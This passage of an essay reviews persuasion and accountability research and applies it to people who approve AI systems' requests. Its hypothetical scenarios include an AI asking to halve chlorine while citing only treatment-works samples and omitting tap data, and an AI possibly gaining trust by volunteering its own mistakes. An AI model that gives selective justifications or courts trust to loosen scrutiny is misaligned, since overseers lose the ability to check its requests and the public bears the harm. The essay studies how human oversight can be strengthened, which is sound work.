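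The studies in the meta-analysis cannot settle this argument, because those on values and those on outcomes differed in other ways too. Of the 15 studies on values, 13 used social policy issues, and in nine the participants knew a lot about the issue. Of the 20 studies on outcomes, 16 used university issues, including 11 that used the comprehensive exam. Resistance could therefore come from engaged values, from knowledge, or from having already taken a side in a public debate. Johnson and Eagly doubted that any single difference of this kind explained the results, since researchers had varied value-relevant involvement in many ways. But they agreed that only new experiments could separate the possible explanations.

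Johnson carried out two such experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*. In both, strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones among people with a personal stake, but only if those people knew little about the topic. The first experiment used participants' own reports of their knowledge, while the second varied how knowledgeable they were. Johnson concluded that a personal stake may increase the effect of argument quality only when attitudes are easy to influence, and may not affect established attitudes.

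This result supports Petty and Cacioppo's view that knowledge changes how involved people respond, but it limits their best-known finding to people who have not yet formed a firm opinion. Kumkale and colleagues later found a similar limit on the influence of credible sources. Most approvers in expert roles know the subject. A database administrator who has seen hundreds of requests to delete old tables may have settled views about them, and a personal stake in the next request may do little to increase the weight they give its justification.

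There is better evidence that people can tell the three motives apart in themselves. According to *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, a report from the Sherifs' tradition, conventional attitude tests are poorly suited to measuring involvement because rigorous methods of choosing questions tend to eliminate those that refer to the person answering. In *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, Cho and Boster (2005) wrote separate questions for each motive about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste, and gave them to 283 students in New England. The students' answers fell into the three expected groups. Impression-relevant involvement was associated with a general tendency to adapt to other people's expectations. Value-relevant involvement was associated with extreme opinions, but so was outcome-relevant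 involvement.

Outcome-relevant involvement also had the strongest association with seeking information. If a personal stake makes people look for more information, it could help approvers in cases like the hospital alarms, where careful reading was not enough. But Cho and Boster measured information seeking by asking, for example, whether students paid attention to articles and television programmes about the topic. Reading about the death penalty out of interest is different from checking a particular claim before a deadline.

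Measuring the motives on separate scales does not show that they have separate effects on persuasion. Researchers were still working on that question in 2007, when *The Effects of Argument Quality and Involvement Type on Attitude Formation* compared the predictions of two-route models with those of social judgement theory.

### When other people bear the consequences

A person can make a very high-stakes decision without being involved in any of these ways. Someone who approves a change to an air traffic system may never fly through that airspace, and others may never learn who approved it. Chaiken expected consequences for other people to prompt systematic processing, and gave jurors as an example. But in the studies of outcome-relevant involvement that Johnson and Eagly reviewed, researchers varied the consequences for the person reading the message. The review also excluded experiments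 that did not clearly vary an issue's connection to participants' view of themselves, so an experiment that varied only how badly a decision could hurt strangers would probably not have qualified.

The standard method nevertheless accidentally compares consequences for oneself with consequences for others. In one of Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 experiments, the less involved students read a proposal to introduce comprehensive exams at a distant, little-known university. Such exams would presumably have been just as unwelcome to the students there, so the overall stakes were similar in the two conditions and the main difference was who would bear the consequences. Argument quality had less effect when other students would bear them.

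This suggests that people do not automatically read as carefully on others' behalf as on their own. But the students had no power over either university's decision, so they had little reason to feel responsible for it. Chaiken's jurors do have power over the verdict. The study also concerned an inconvenient exam, and people might respond differently to a risk of injury or death.

A study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock comes closer to a juror's situation, because participants judged evidence from a murder trial. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on their preconceptions when processing the evidence, but only if they had this expectation before they saw it. Although the decision concerned someone else's fate, Tetlock varied whether participants would have to justify themselves, not how much the defendant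 stood to lose, so the study doesn't test the effect of stakes for others.

A direct test would give people real decisions that affect only strangers. Researchers would vary the seriousness of the possible harm and the quality of the justification, while keeping participants' pay and anonymity the same. They would need to compare approval rates for strong and weak justifications, not just measure overall approval. Suppose people approve 80% of requests with strong justifications and 40% of those with weak ones when little harm is possible, but 60% and 5% when someone could die. They approve fewer requests when someone could die, but their sensitivity to the quality of the justification rises from 40 to 55 points. If the rates when someone could die were instead 50% and 10%, the gap would still be 40 points, so people would have become more cautious but no better at distinguishing good justifications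 from bad ones.

Harm to strangers could also create any of the three kinds of involvement. A conscientious doctor may treat patients' safety as a personal goal, which can fit Johnson and Eagly's definition of an outcome if the doctor expects to achieve it soon and through their own efforts. Another approver may feel that endangering people violates a deeply held principle, and a third may worry about what colleagues will think. If Johnson and Eagly are right, these people will respond differently to the same justification, so telling approvers that lives are at stake may not have one predictable effect.

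### Four approvers

Suppose an AI system at a water company asks permission to halve the chlorine in one town's supply for a month because residents have complained about the taste. The system reports that 200 recent samples from the treatment works contained no harmful bacteria. This is true, but the chlorine also protects the water on its way through the town's old pipes, and the system mentions no samples from people's taps. If bacteria can grow in the pipes, hundreds of people could fall ill, and that danger is the same whoever receives the request.

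An approver who lives in the town and drinks the water is the closest match to the students in the standard experiments. Based on the average result, this approver should respond more to the quality of the justification than someone who lives elsewhere. Cho and Boster's findings suggest that they may also look for more information, such as recent test results from the taps. But the flaw concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the involved students at Nijmegen rarely noticed flaws of that kind. An engineer who has approved many similar changes may also have a settled opinion, in which case Johnson's dissertation gives less reason to expect a benefit.

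A personal stake can also change someone's initial opinion. Johnson and Eagly pointed out that students who learned that an unwelcome policy might affect them could have turned against it before hearing any arguments. The 1981 exam experiment found no sign of this, but its test relied on only 18 students. A resident who fears contaminated water might refuse the request at once, which would be the right decision here but would not show that they had understood the problem. Bearing the harm does not guarantee a good decision either. Grigorev let the command run even though he stood to lose his own course platform.

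Suppose the request goes to a duty manager who lives elsewhere but will take the blame if people become ill. The manager's stake is closest to impression-relevant involvement, which had no measurable effect on sensitivity to argument quality in the five studies that Johnson and Eagly found. The participants seem to have protected themselves by holding moderate opinions. An approver often has no moderate option and may instead choose whichever answer is easier to defend. That could mean refusing if the company blames people only for accidents, or approving if it also blames them for delays.

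In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected their answers to remain confidential. Others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, and were told that this person was liberal, that this person was conservative, or nothing about the person's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and others afterwards.

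The results supported three predictions. People who knew their audience's views moved their own towards them, which is an easy way to avoid criticism. When people did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position, they thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

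The duty manager's response may therefore depend on who will ask for an explanation and when. If the manager's boss is known to want fewer complaints about the taste, approving the request is the obvious way to please them. If a respected outside engineer might review the decision, and the manager does not know what that engineer thinks, the manager has a reason to look for weaknesses in the request. A manager asked for a written explanation only after deciding would mostly defend the decision. In Government Executive (2017), an accountability researcher lists much the same conditions and says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

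These findings are encouraging but indirect, because Tetlock and colleagues did not vary the quality of any arguments. They scored the complexity of people's thoughts, for instance whether someone recognised both the deterrent value of capital punishment and the risk of executing an innocent person. The study therefore cannot show whether self-critical people are better at rejecting bad arguments. Expecting a recorded conversation with a fellow participant is also much milder than expecting an inquiry into an outbreak of disease.

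An approver's values could make them more or less receptive to the request. Someone who believes that water companies should not be allowed to take risks with public health will probably resist it, and the average d of −0.48 describes people in roughly that position. Someone who objects on principle to chemicals in drinking water will welcome it. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about this second approver, because Johnson and Eagly left out messages that participants already agreed with. Social judgement theory predicts that people will regard such messages as fair and objective, so this approver might accept the samples from the treatment works without asking about the taps.

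Caring more about an issue may not make people better at judging arguments about it. Hall and Householder (2007), in *Objective rejection*, studied what predicts how people assess argument quality. The main predictor, and often the only one, was whether they already agreed with the message. The importance of the issue did not predict their assessments, and the effect of agreement was more consistent when the issue was important. The study measured how people rate arguments, not whether they act on them, but it suggests that a strongly committed approver could feel they had examined a request thoroughly and still be judging it by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

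Last, the request might go to a contractor in another country who has never heard of the town, has no particular views about chlorine and will not have to explain the decision to anyone. Under either persuasion model, there is little reason to expect this person to read carefully, unless they enjoy that kind of thinking or Chaiken was right about consequences for others. They may rely on the system's record or on the reassuring number of samples. They would not necessarily ignore the reasons, since students who expected toothpaste in the razor experiment still preferred the razor with the better arguments. But the risk of hundreds of people falling ill would make the contractor read more carefully only if it mattered to them in some way, and the experiments on involvement have mostly ensured that the issue mattered to participants by making it affect them personally.

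## When people decide they have checked enough

Someone who cares about the outcome of a request still has to decide when to stop examining it. In the heuristic-systematic model, two principles govern that decision. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call the first the least-effort principle: other things being equal, people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement. The second is the sufficiency principle: people make more effort when the easy way leaves them below their sufficiency threshold. How much they examine a message depends on how far below it they are:

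confidence gap = desired confidence − present confidence

People first try a simple rule, such as "experts know best". If the rule makes them as confident as they want to be, they stop. Otherwise they work through the arguments, as far as they are able to, until they reach that level of confidence.

Higher stakes should raise an approver's desired confidence, at least when the approver feels involved. A trusted source raises present confidence, so deference can offset the effect of stakes. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 100, of an approver's confidence that approval is the right decision, after seeing who is asking but before reading the reasons.

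| Request | Desired confidence | Present confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, unfamiliar system | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Major, unfamiliar system | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Minor, trusted system | 70 | 75 | None |
| Major, trusted system | 90 | 75 | 15 |

The higher stakes add 20 points to desired confidence, but trust adds 25 to present confidence. The approver therefore has less reason to examine a major request from the trusted system than a minor one from the unfamiliar system. Stakes still affect how closely the approver reads the trusted system's requests. But if trust had raised present confidence to 95, there would be no gap between present and desired confidence for either request, and the approver might read neither justification.

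Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, similarly said that low-stakes tasks gave them little reason to verify anything. They also described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. These are recollections, and people's explanations of their checking may differ from what determines it.

The sufficiency principle can hold even if there is only one kind of processing. In Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process theory, people also start thinking when they know less than they want to and stop when they know enough. Kruglanski and Thompson distinguish wanting an accurate answer from wanting to feel sure of one. Someone who mainly wants to feel sure will tend to settle on a conclusion sooner. High stakes could strengthen either desire, so a worried approver might keep reading or might seize on the first reassuring fact about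 the system.

A person can also close the gap and still be wrong. The doctor who read the request about hospital alarms could have become fully confident without learning that the trial ward had gained two nurses.

### When other people disagree with the message

If the principle is correct, people should read carefully even when little is at stake, provided something lowers their present confidence. In 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken tested this by giving people a message along with information about other people's opinions, which either matched the message or contradicted it. In the first of two experiments, some participants believed their task was important and others believed it was unimportant.

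Participants with an important task processed the message systematically whether it agreed with or contradicted other people's reported opinion. Those with an unimportant task did so only when the message contradicted that opinion. When it agreed, they relied mainly on the rule that other people are usually right. In the second experiment, everyone believed the task was unimportant. Attitudes in both experiments generally followed the same pattern as processing.

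Maheswaran and Chaiken argue that the contradiction made the rule less reassuring, so even people who did not want much confidence had less than they wanted. Surprise is another possible explanation, since people may look harder at anything unexpected without considering how sure they are. On either account, a conflicting opinion can prompt scrutiny even when the stakes do not.

More recent evidence suggests that conflict between sources can have only a modest effect on whether people feel they have enough information. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary about a product and user reviews of it. When the two agreed, 89.3% of participants' comments indicated that they had enough information. When they conflicted, the figure fell to 80.6%, which halved the odds that a participant would feel adequately informed. The comments do not measure how carefully participants had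 read.

An obvious mistake can have a stronger effect. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Approvers get this reminder only after noticing an error, so they will seldom get it from a system that is usually right or whose errors are hard to see.

### How a source affects careful reading

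Chaiken and Maheswaran next examined how a cue affects people who are already reading carefully. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), participants evaluated an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. To make the task important, the researchers told some participants that they belonged to a small group whose opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told others that they belonged to a large group in which individual opinions hardly mattered, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere.

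Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture. Afterwards, participants rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description. The table shows what determined the ratings.

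| Task | Arguments | What determined attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source's credibility |
| Important | Clear, but at odds with the source's credibility | The arguments |
| Important | Clear, and in line with the source's credibility | The arguments and the source, independently |
| Important | Ambiguous | The arguments and the source, which also affected how people interpreted the arguments |

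In the heuristic-systematic model, an important task can lead to three results: attenuation (the arguments override the cue), additivity (both contribute) and bias (the cue changes how people interpret the arguments). Participants who read the ambiguous description had more favourable thoughts about the machine if they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports*, and those thoughts influenced their ratings. The magazine's name also raised the ratings directly.

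The evidence for bias relies partly on the thoughts participants listed. Those who already liked the machine because of the magazine's name might have found favourable thoughts easier to list, so the thoughts would be a result of their attitude. The same participants also learned both that their opinions would count and that the product would be available to them, so the results cannot show whether influence or personal relevance mattered more. Their influence makes them more like an approver than the students in the exam experiment were, since those students had no say over the policy, but the subject was only an answering machine.

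It can be reasonable to interpret an ambiguous statement by considering who made it, because a careful organisation is more likely than a careless one to have had a good reason for an unclear sentence. *Persuasion and Pragmatics* discusses a proposed "guru effect", in which a credible source changes attitudes by leading people to interpret ambiguous material more favourably. But an approver who gives a trusted source the benefit of the doubt may never ask the question that would have resolved the ambiguity.

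Careful readers do seem to consider how reliable a cue is. In a 1998 study by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, researchers told students that a poll had found 80% of their fellow students in favour of comprehensive exams, or 80% against. The poll had surveyed either ten students or 1,000, and the researchers gave no arguments. Students whom the exams would not affect followed the majority whatever the size of the poll. Those whom the exams would affect gave the larger poll more weight, but their thoughts about the exams also leaned towards the majority's view.

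The amount someone thinks also does not reveal whether they are biased. In a 1996 study by Chen and colleagues, people read a balanced essay about broadcasting election results before the polls closed. They expected to discuss it with a partner whose opinion they knew. The researchers had prompted some to think about getting along with others and some to think about finding the correct answer. Both groups listed the same number of thoughts about the issue, but those concerned with getting along moved much closer to their partner's opinion. A long record of an approver's deliberations may therefore not show whether they favoured the conclusion from the start.

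### Trustworthy sources receive less scrutiny

Trusting a source can also lead people to read less. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) summarises a 1995 study in which Joseph Priester and Richard Petty tested this. People expect others to argue in their own interest, so someone who argues against it seems especially honest. Priester and Petty varied whether a source argued against its own interest and whether the arguments were strong or weak. Participants were less sensitive to argument quality when the source seemed more trustworthy.

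The reduction was greatest among people low in need for cognition. Those who enjoy effortful thinking distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whether or not the source had argued against its own interest. Trust seems to have narrowed the confidence gap enough for people low in need for cognition to stop scrutinizing the arguments, whereas the others continued, perhaps because they wanted more confidence or simply liked to think.

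Unexpected behaviour reduces scrutiny when people take it as a sign of honesty, but can increase scrutiny when they can't explain it so easily. In the first experiment of a 2001 study by Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 66 students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. A writer seemed more trustworthy when he recommended another person instead of himself. A Black writer did not seem more trustworthy when he recommended the children of former students instead of minority students, because readers could see this as either fair-minded or disloyal. But his choice surprised them, and in a second experiment this kind of surprise led people to examine the arguments more closely.

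An AI system might gain trust by appearing to argue against its own interest, for example by volunteering that it made a mistake in an earlier job or by recommending a cheaper competitor. This is an inference, since Priester and Petty studied human sources. A person who argues against their own interest gives something up, which is evidence of their honesty. An AI system may lose nothing by writing the same thing, but an approver could still find it reassuring and read the next request less carefully.

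### Judging the source by its arguments

People who read carefully can still defer to the source if they use the arguments to judge how expert it is. In the 1981 exam experiment, the researchers asked students to judge how qualified the author was, setting aside how they felt about what he said. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, point out that argument quality affected the answers much more (F = 39.20) than the description of the source did (F = 4.86). Students with a stake in the exam may have examined the arguments, concluded that the author was an expert, and then relied on the rule that experts are usually right.

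In *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005) tested this idea with 100 psychology students in Basel. The students read an article proposing that their degree should include fewer compulsory credits in biological psychology. Some were told that the author was about to complete a master's degree in psychology, some that he was a less advanced chemistry student, and some nothing about him. Strong arguments raised students' ratings of his expertise by about 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, while the better credentials raised them by about 0.9 compared with the worse ones.

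Perceived expertise accounted for some of the arguments' influence on opinions. When the researchers controlled for it, the standardised effect of argument quality fell by about 30%, from 0.54 to 0.38. In the 2004 study, which had 97 participants, the drop in a similar calculation was only 10%, from 0.60 to 0.54, and the indirect effect was significant only on a one-sided test. The calculations cannot show which judgement came first. A student might have rated the author highly because they liked the proposal.

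Readers who think they know little about a subject may be more likely to take this indirect path. A third study used a website that recommended a vaccination for people travelling to India. Perceived expertise accounted for some of the effect of argument quality among readers who thought they knew little, but not among those who thought they knew a lot. The 2004 study found only a tendency in that direction.

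If Reimer and colleagues are right, an approver can be sensitive to argument quality and still defer to the system. They might check the two paragraphs of a justification that they understand, find them competent, and trust the system on the technical appendix that they don't. This would be sensible if competence in one part were a good guide to competence in the other. It may be a poor guide with a language model, which can explain the easy part well and still make a mistake in the hard part.

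### When the reasons are too hard to assess

A reader who wants more confidence but cannot follow the arguments has to fall back on something easier to judge, such as the source's reputation or manner. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) applies the heuristic-systematic model to AI and lists fluent language, an authoritative tone and a credible-looking interface as cues of this kind.

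People recognise to some extent that difficult solutions are harder to verify. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem, compared with 68.2% for a difficult one. These are self-assessments, so the share who could have verified the difficult solution may be lower.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for checking AI-generated answers, including a source document and an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, participants accepted more answers, including lists and summaries that were hard to validate. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, but it seemed to increase their trust in the AI system that had produced the answers. The explanation may have raised their confidence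 without making them much better able to check the answers.

In *Raising the Stakes*, David Johnson (2025) studied motivation in a difficult task. He asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI system's advice, which was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and that poor accuracy would reduce a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and that a bonus of £4.50 depended on a stricter accuracy standard. With the AI's advice, the second group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the wrong advice. The groups reported similar trust in the system.

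The most informative cases are those where a participant was right at first and the AI then disagreed. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep their correct answer. At raised stakes, the estimated benefit of extra time was close to zero. These estimates fit better with time ceasing to help than with Johnson's description of deference growing with deliberation. Johnson suggests that the pictures made it hard for people to check their own judgements, so pressure may have pushed them towards the AI. With so few participants, this account is only plausible, but it matches what the heuristic-systematic model predicts for motivated people who cannot evaluate the evidence.

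Someone with a remaining gap can also decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI advice was nearly always wrong. In some conditions, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows how often people declined in two of the five experiments.

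| How participants got AI advice | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In another of the experiments, access to AI advice raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when it was. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer, but stakes had a similar effect with and without it. This is roughly what we would expect from subtracting present confidence from desired confidence, if stakes change desired confidence and advice changes present confidence, although advice had a far larger effect. The stake was only a ten-cent gain or loss, and a serious one could shift desired confidence much more.

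People who cannot inspect the evidence sometimes look for a second source. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users of AI systems that describe images were content with brief answers when little was at stake. For medication labels and medical reports, they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. This is what one would expect from people who have a high threshold but cannot assess the original answer. The second source is still a cue. Agreement between AI tools is also weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

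### An AI system with a good record

Suppose an AI system that plans maintenance for a power network asks a control-room supervisor for permission to disconnect a major transmission line. A mistake could black out a city. Of the system's 300 earlier requests, 294 were sound, but all 300 concerned small local lines. In its justification, the system writes that the remaining lines "will stay within normal limits" and includes a simulation that the supervisor does not know how to check.

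The 1994 experiment suggests how the record might influence a supervisor who takes the decision seriously. If the justification plainly stated that the backup line was already out of service, that fact should outweigh the record. If the reasons were clear and good, the record should make the supervisor even more confident. But "normal limits" could refer to an average day or to the hottest day of the year. A supervisor who trusts the system may assume the phrase covers the hottest day, while one who doesn't may ask whether it does. This is an inference, because the experiment's participants judged a product description from a magazine or a shop.

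*Counting the Bandages* (2026) treats a similar problem as a trade-off between the effort of checking and the harm from missing an error. In its mathematical model, people check less when they believe the AI makes fewer errors. If their beliefs are accurate and some checking is still worthwhile, a better AI system saves them time but does not reduce the number of errors they miss.

Suppose every ten minutes of checking catches half of the remaining errors, and a supervisor is willing to miss an error in 1% of requests. If 8% of requests contain an error, they need to check for 30 minutes, because three halvings reduce 8% to 1%. If the system improves and only 2% contain an error, they need only ten minutes and still miss an error in 1% of requests.

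Now suppose 8% of requests about major lines contain an error, but the supervisor assumes the rate is 2%, as it is for local lines. They stop checking after ten minutes and miss an error in 4% of requests. If the danger of a blackout makes them want to miss errors in no more than 0.25% of requests, they check for 30 minutes but still miss errors in 1%. A well-informed supervisor would have checked for the same 30 minutes when the stakes were lower. In this invented example, misplaced trust cancels the effect of the stakes on checking time, and the supervisor believes the decision is four times safer than it is.

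It is less certain that real people check in proportion to their trust. *Counting the Bandages* tested some of its predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people who use chatbots may verify answers routinely, however much they trust them. A supervisor who always phones the substation before disconnecting a line would do so even with a system they trusted.

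In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), the researchers removed some steps from an AI system's advice and measured how many of them people supplied in their own answers. Participants' confidence in the AI was not associated with how many missing steps they supplied, but those who were more confident in themselves supplied more. People who received the incomplete advice supplied fewer than people who received no advice. Seeing an answer seems to have mattered more than how much they said they trusted the AI.

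*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68), although it was no more complete or valid than other people's. The reported p-values imply only about 20 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on quality. Its results still suggest that trust can make people confident enough to stop checking without improving their work.

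None of these experiments varied the stakes, the system's record and the quality of its justification together, so the claim that a good record can cancel the effect of high stakes on an approver remains an inference. To test it, researchers could give supervisors sound and unsound requests from systems with long or short records, and vary the danger of a blackout. If the inference is right, greater danger should widen the gap in approval between sound and unsound requests less when the record is long. Researchers could also tell some supervisors that an independent engineer disagrees with the request. Given Maheswaran and Chaiken's results, this might lead even supervisors satisfied with the record to read carefully.

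## Whether higher stakes make judgements more accurate

Higher stakes could change how much effort people put in, how sensitive they are to the quality of reasons, and how often they decide correctly. Any of these can improve without the others. A supervisor who wants more confidence before disconnecting a power line may read the justification four times without noticing its flaw, or weigh its reasons well and still decide wrongly because it leaves out a crucial fact.

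Experiments with cash stakes usually measure effort and correctness without varying argument quality, so they can show whether higher stakes improve decisions but not whether people gave more weight to good reasons.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Economists sometimes dismiss laboratory evidence of poor reasoning on the grounds that people would answer correctly if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students first answered two questions for no bonus. They then answered two questions of another kind for a possible bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130), paid if their answer to one of the two, chosen at random, was correct. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. The bonuses were real, and the laboratory was known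 for never deceiving participants.

The questions came from four tasks that people often get wrong. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, the obvious answer is incorrect. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.

The second task was about base rates, or how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.095), or about 8%. People who ignore how rare the disease is give a much higher figure.

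In the third task, a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and students had to choose the ones that could prove the friend wrong. The answer is 8 and brown, but people often choose green. Students also saw an easier version of the second task, with counts of women instead of percentages, and of the third, with drinkers' ages in a bar instead of coloured cards.

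The table compares the two bonuses on these tasks. The figures are calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +10 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points |
| Base rates, counts | 52% | 25% | +8 points |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | −5 points |
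| Cards, drinking age | 28% | 59% | +3 points |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the fourth task, students saw an irrelevant number and then estimated quantities such as how many minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Students with the large bonus spent 24% longer on this task, but the irrelevant number influenced their estimates just as much. Across all the tasks, the large bonus increased response times by 39%.

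The 95% confidence intervals rule out improvements of more than about four percentage points on the two abstract versions, but allow improvements as large as 14 to 18 points on the easier versions. An incentive of a month's income therefore improved accuracy very little on the abstract problems, but it may have helped moderately on those in a more familiar form.

Enke and colleagues suggest that many of the students did not know how to approach the problem, and that extra effort did not help them work it out. An additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Anyone who pauses over the bat-and-ball question can test the obvious answer, since a ball at 10 shillings and a bat at 110 would cost 120, but someone who does not know how to use base rates has no such easy test. The students' confidence also hardly changed with the size of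 the bonus. They may have sensed that the extra time was not helping, or they may have been sure of their answers anyway.

### Which mistakes payment can correct

Smaller payments have improved some judgements. According to the University of Cambridge, psychologists there and at New York University found that a "tiny cash reward" for accuracy helped people tell true news from misinformation. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, payment reduced partisan bias in judgements of political headlines by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. Rewarding people instead for identifying headlines that their political allies would like made them less accurate.

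Many of these people presumably had some relevant knowledge but also a reason to disregard it. Others may have known the answer and reported it only when paid. In either case, the payment counteracted a competing motive. Such a motive was not the main obstacle in the Nairobi card task.

Higher stakes should therefore help most when an approver is answering too quickly or has some reason to prefer the wrong answer. They should help less when the approver lacks a method or a crucial fact, unless they prompt the approver to find it. The stakes also need to reward accuracy. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a project on time is rewarded for something else, much like the people paid to please their political allies. Most of the improvement in the news experiments came from accepting true headlines, so they give less reason to expect that higher stakes will help approvers reject bad requests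 than that they will help them accept good ones.

### Weighing the effort of checking AI advice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, applied similar reasoning to AI advice. Earlier researchers had often blamed people's acceptance of wrong advice on mental biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people also weigh the costs and benefits of checking, though not necessarily consciously. In its simplest form, their account implies that people will check when:

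increase in the chance of being right × reward for being right > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and a careful check would catch every error. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. On average, that is worth a fifth of a cent if a correct answer earns one cent, and ten cents if it earns 50. An explanation helps if it makes checking easier, but not if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem alone.

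The researchers tested this account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes. Sometimes it also showed its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong, so participants who checked the route carefully could detect every error.

The researchers first varied the difficulty of the mazes. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. It did reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes, where tracing a highlighted line takes much less work than solving the maze.

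Next, the researchers made the explanation harder to use by writing the route out as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". Participants accepted more wrong suggestions with this list than with the highlighted route, and the list was apparently no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, they made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion.

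Finally, they varied the reward in the hardest mazes, paying 114 participants one cent for each correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. But at least for these mazes, highlighting the route to make checking easier had an estimated effect more than twice as large as multiplying the reward by 50.

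The account may not apply as well to other tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried questions about Wikipedia passages in two studies, but stopped both early because the effects did not seem large. They concluded that even the longer passages were easy to skim. That explanation is reasonable, but most of the evidence still comes from mazes, where an error is a line through a wall, which is much easier to see than a false assumption in a request to change a hospital's alarms.

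### Caution without better judgement

For the experiment on rewards, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported only how often people accepted wrong suggestions. This figure can fall because people get better at spotting errors or because they become more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

Suppose an AI system asks an engineer to approve 100 changes to a bank's payment software. Eighty are safe, and 20 would cause payments to fail. The engineer cannot tell which are which and approves 90% of both kinds. Then a manager warns that another failure could ruin the bank, and the engineer approves only 60% of both. In the table, each harmful change approved counts as a loss of ten units, and each safe change refused counts as a loss of one. The last two rows show other ways of deciding.

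| Way of deciding | Safe changes approved, of 80 | Harmful changes approved, of 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 72 | 18 | 188 |
| After the warning | 48 | 12 | 152 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Telling the two kinds apart fairly well | 68 | 5 | 62 |

After the warning, the engineer approves a third fewer harmful changes and a third fewer safe ones, so harmful changes still make up 20% of all approvals. A researcher who recorded only approvals of harmful changes would report an improvement.

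The extra caution reduces the total cost because harmful changes are so expensive here. But if caution is the only benefit, the bank could reduce the cost further by refusing every request, and would not need the engineer's judgement. If harmful changes cost only twice as much as refusing safe ones, approving everything would be cheapest. An approver is worth having only if they can tell at least some safe requests from harmful ones.

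If people accept more right advice and also less wrong advice, however, a general change in caution cannot explain the result.

### Stakes and AI advice in recent experiments

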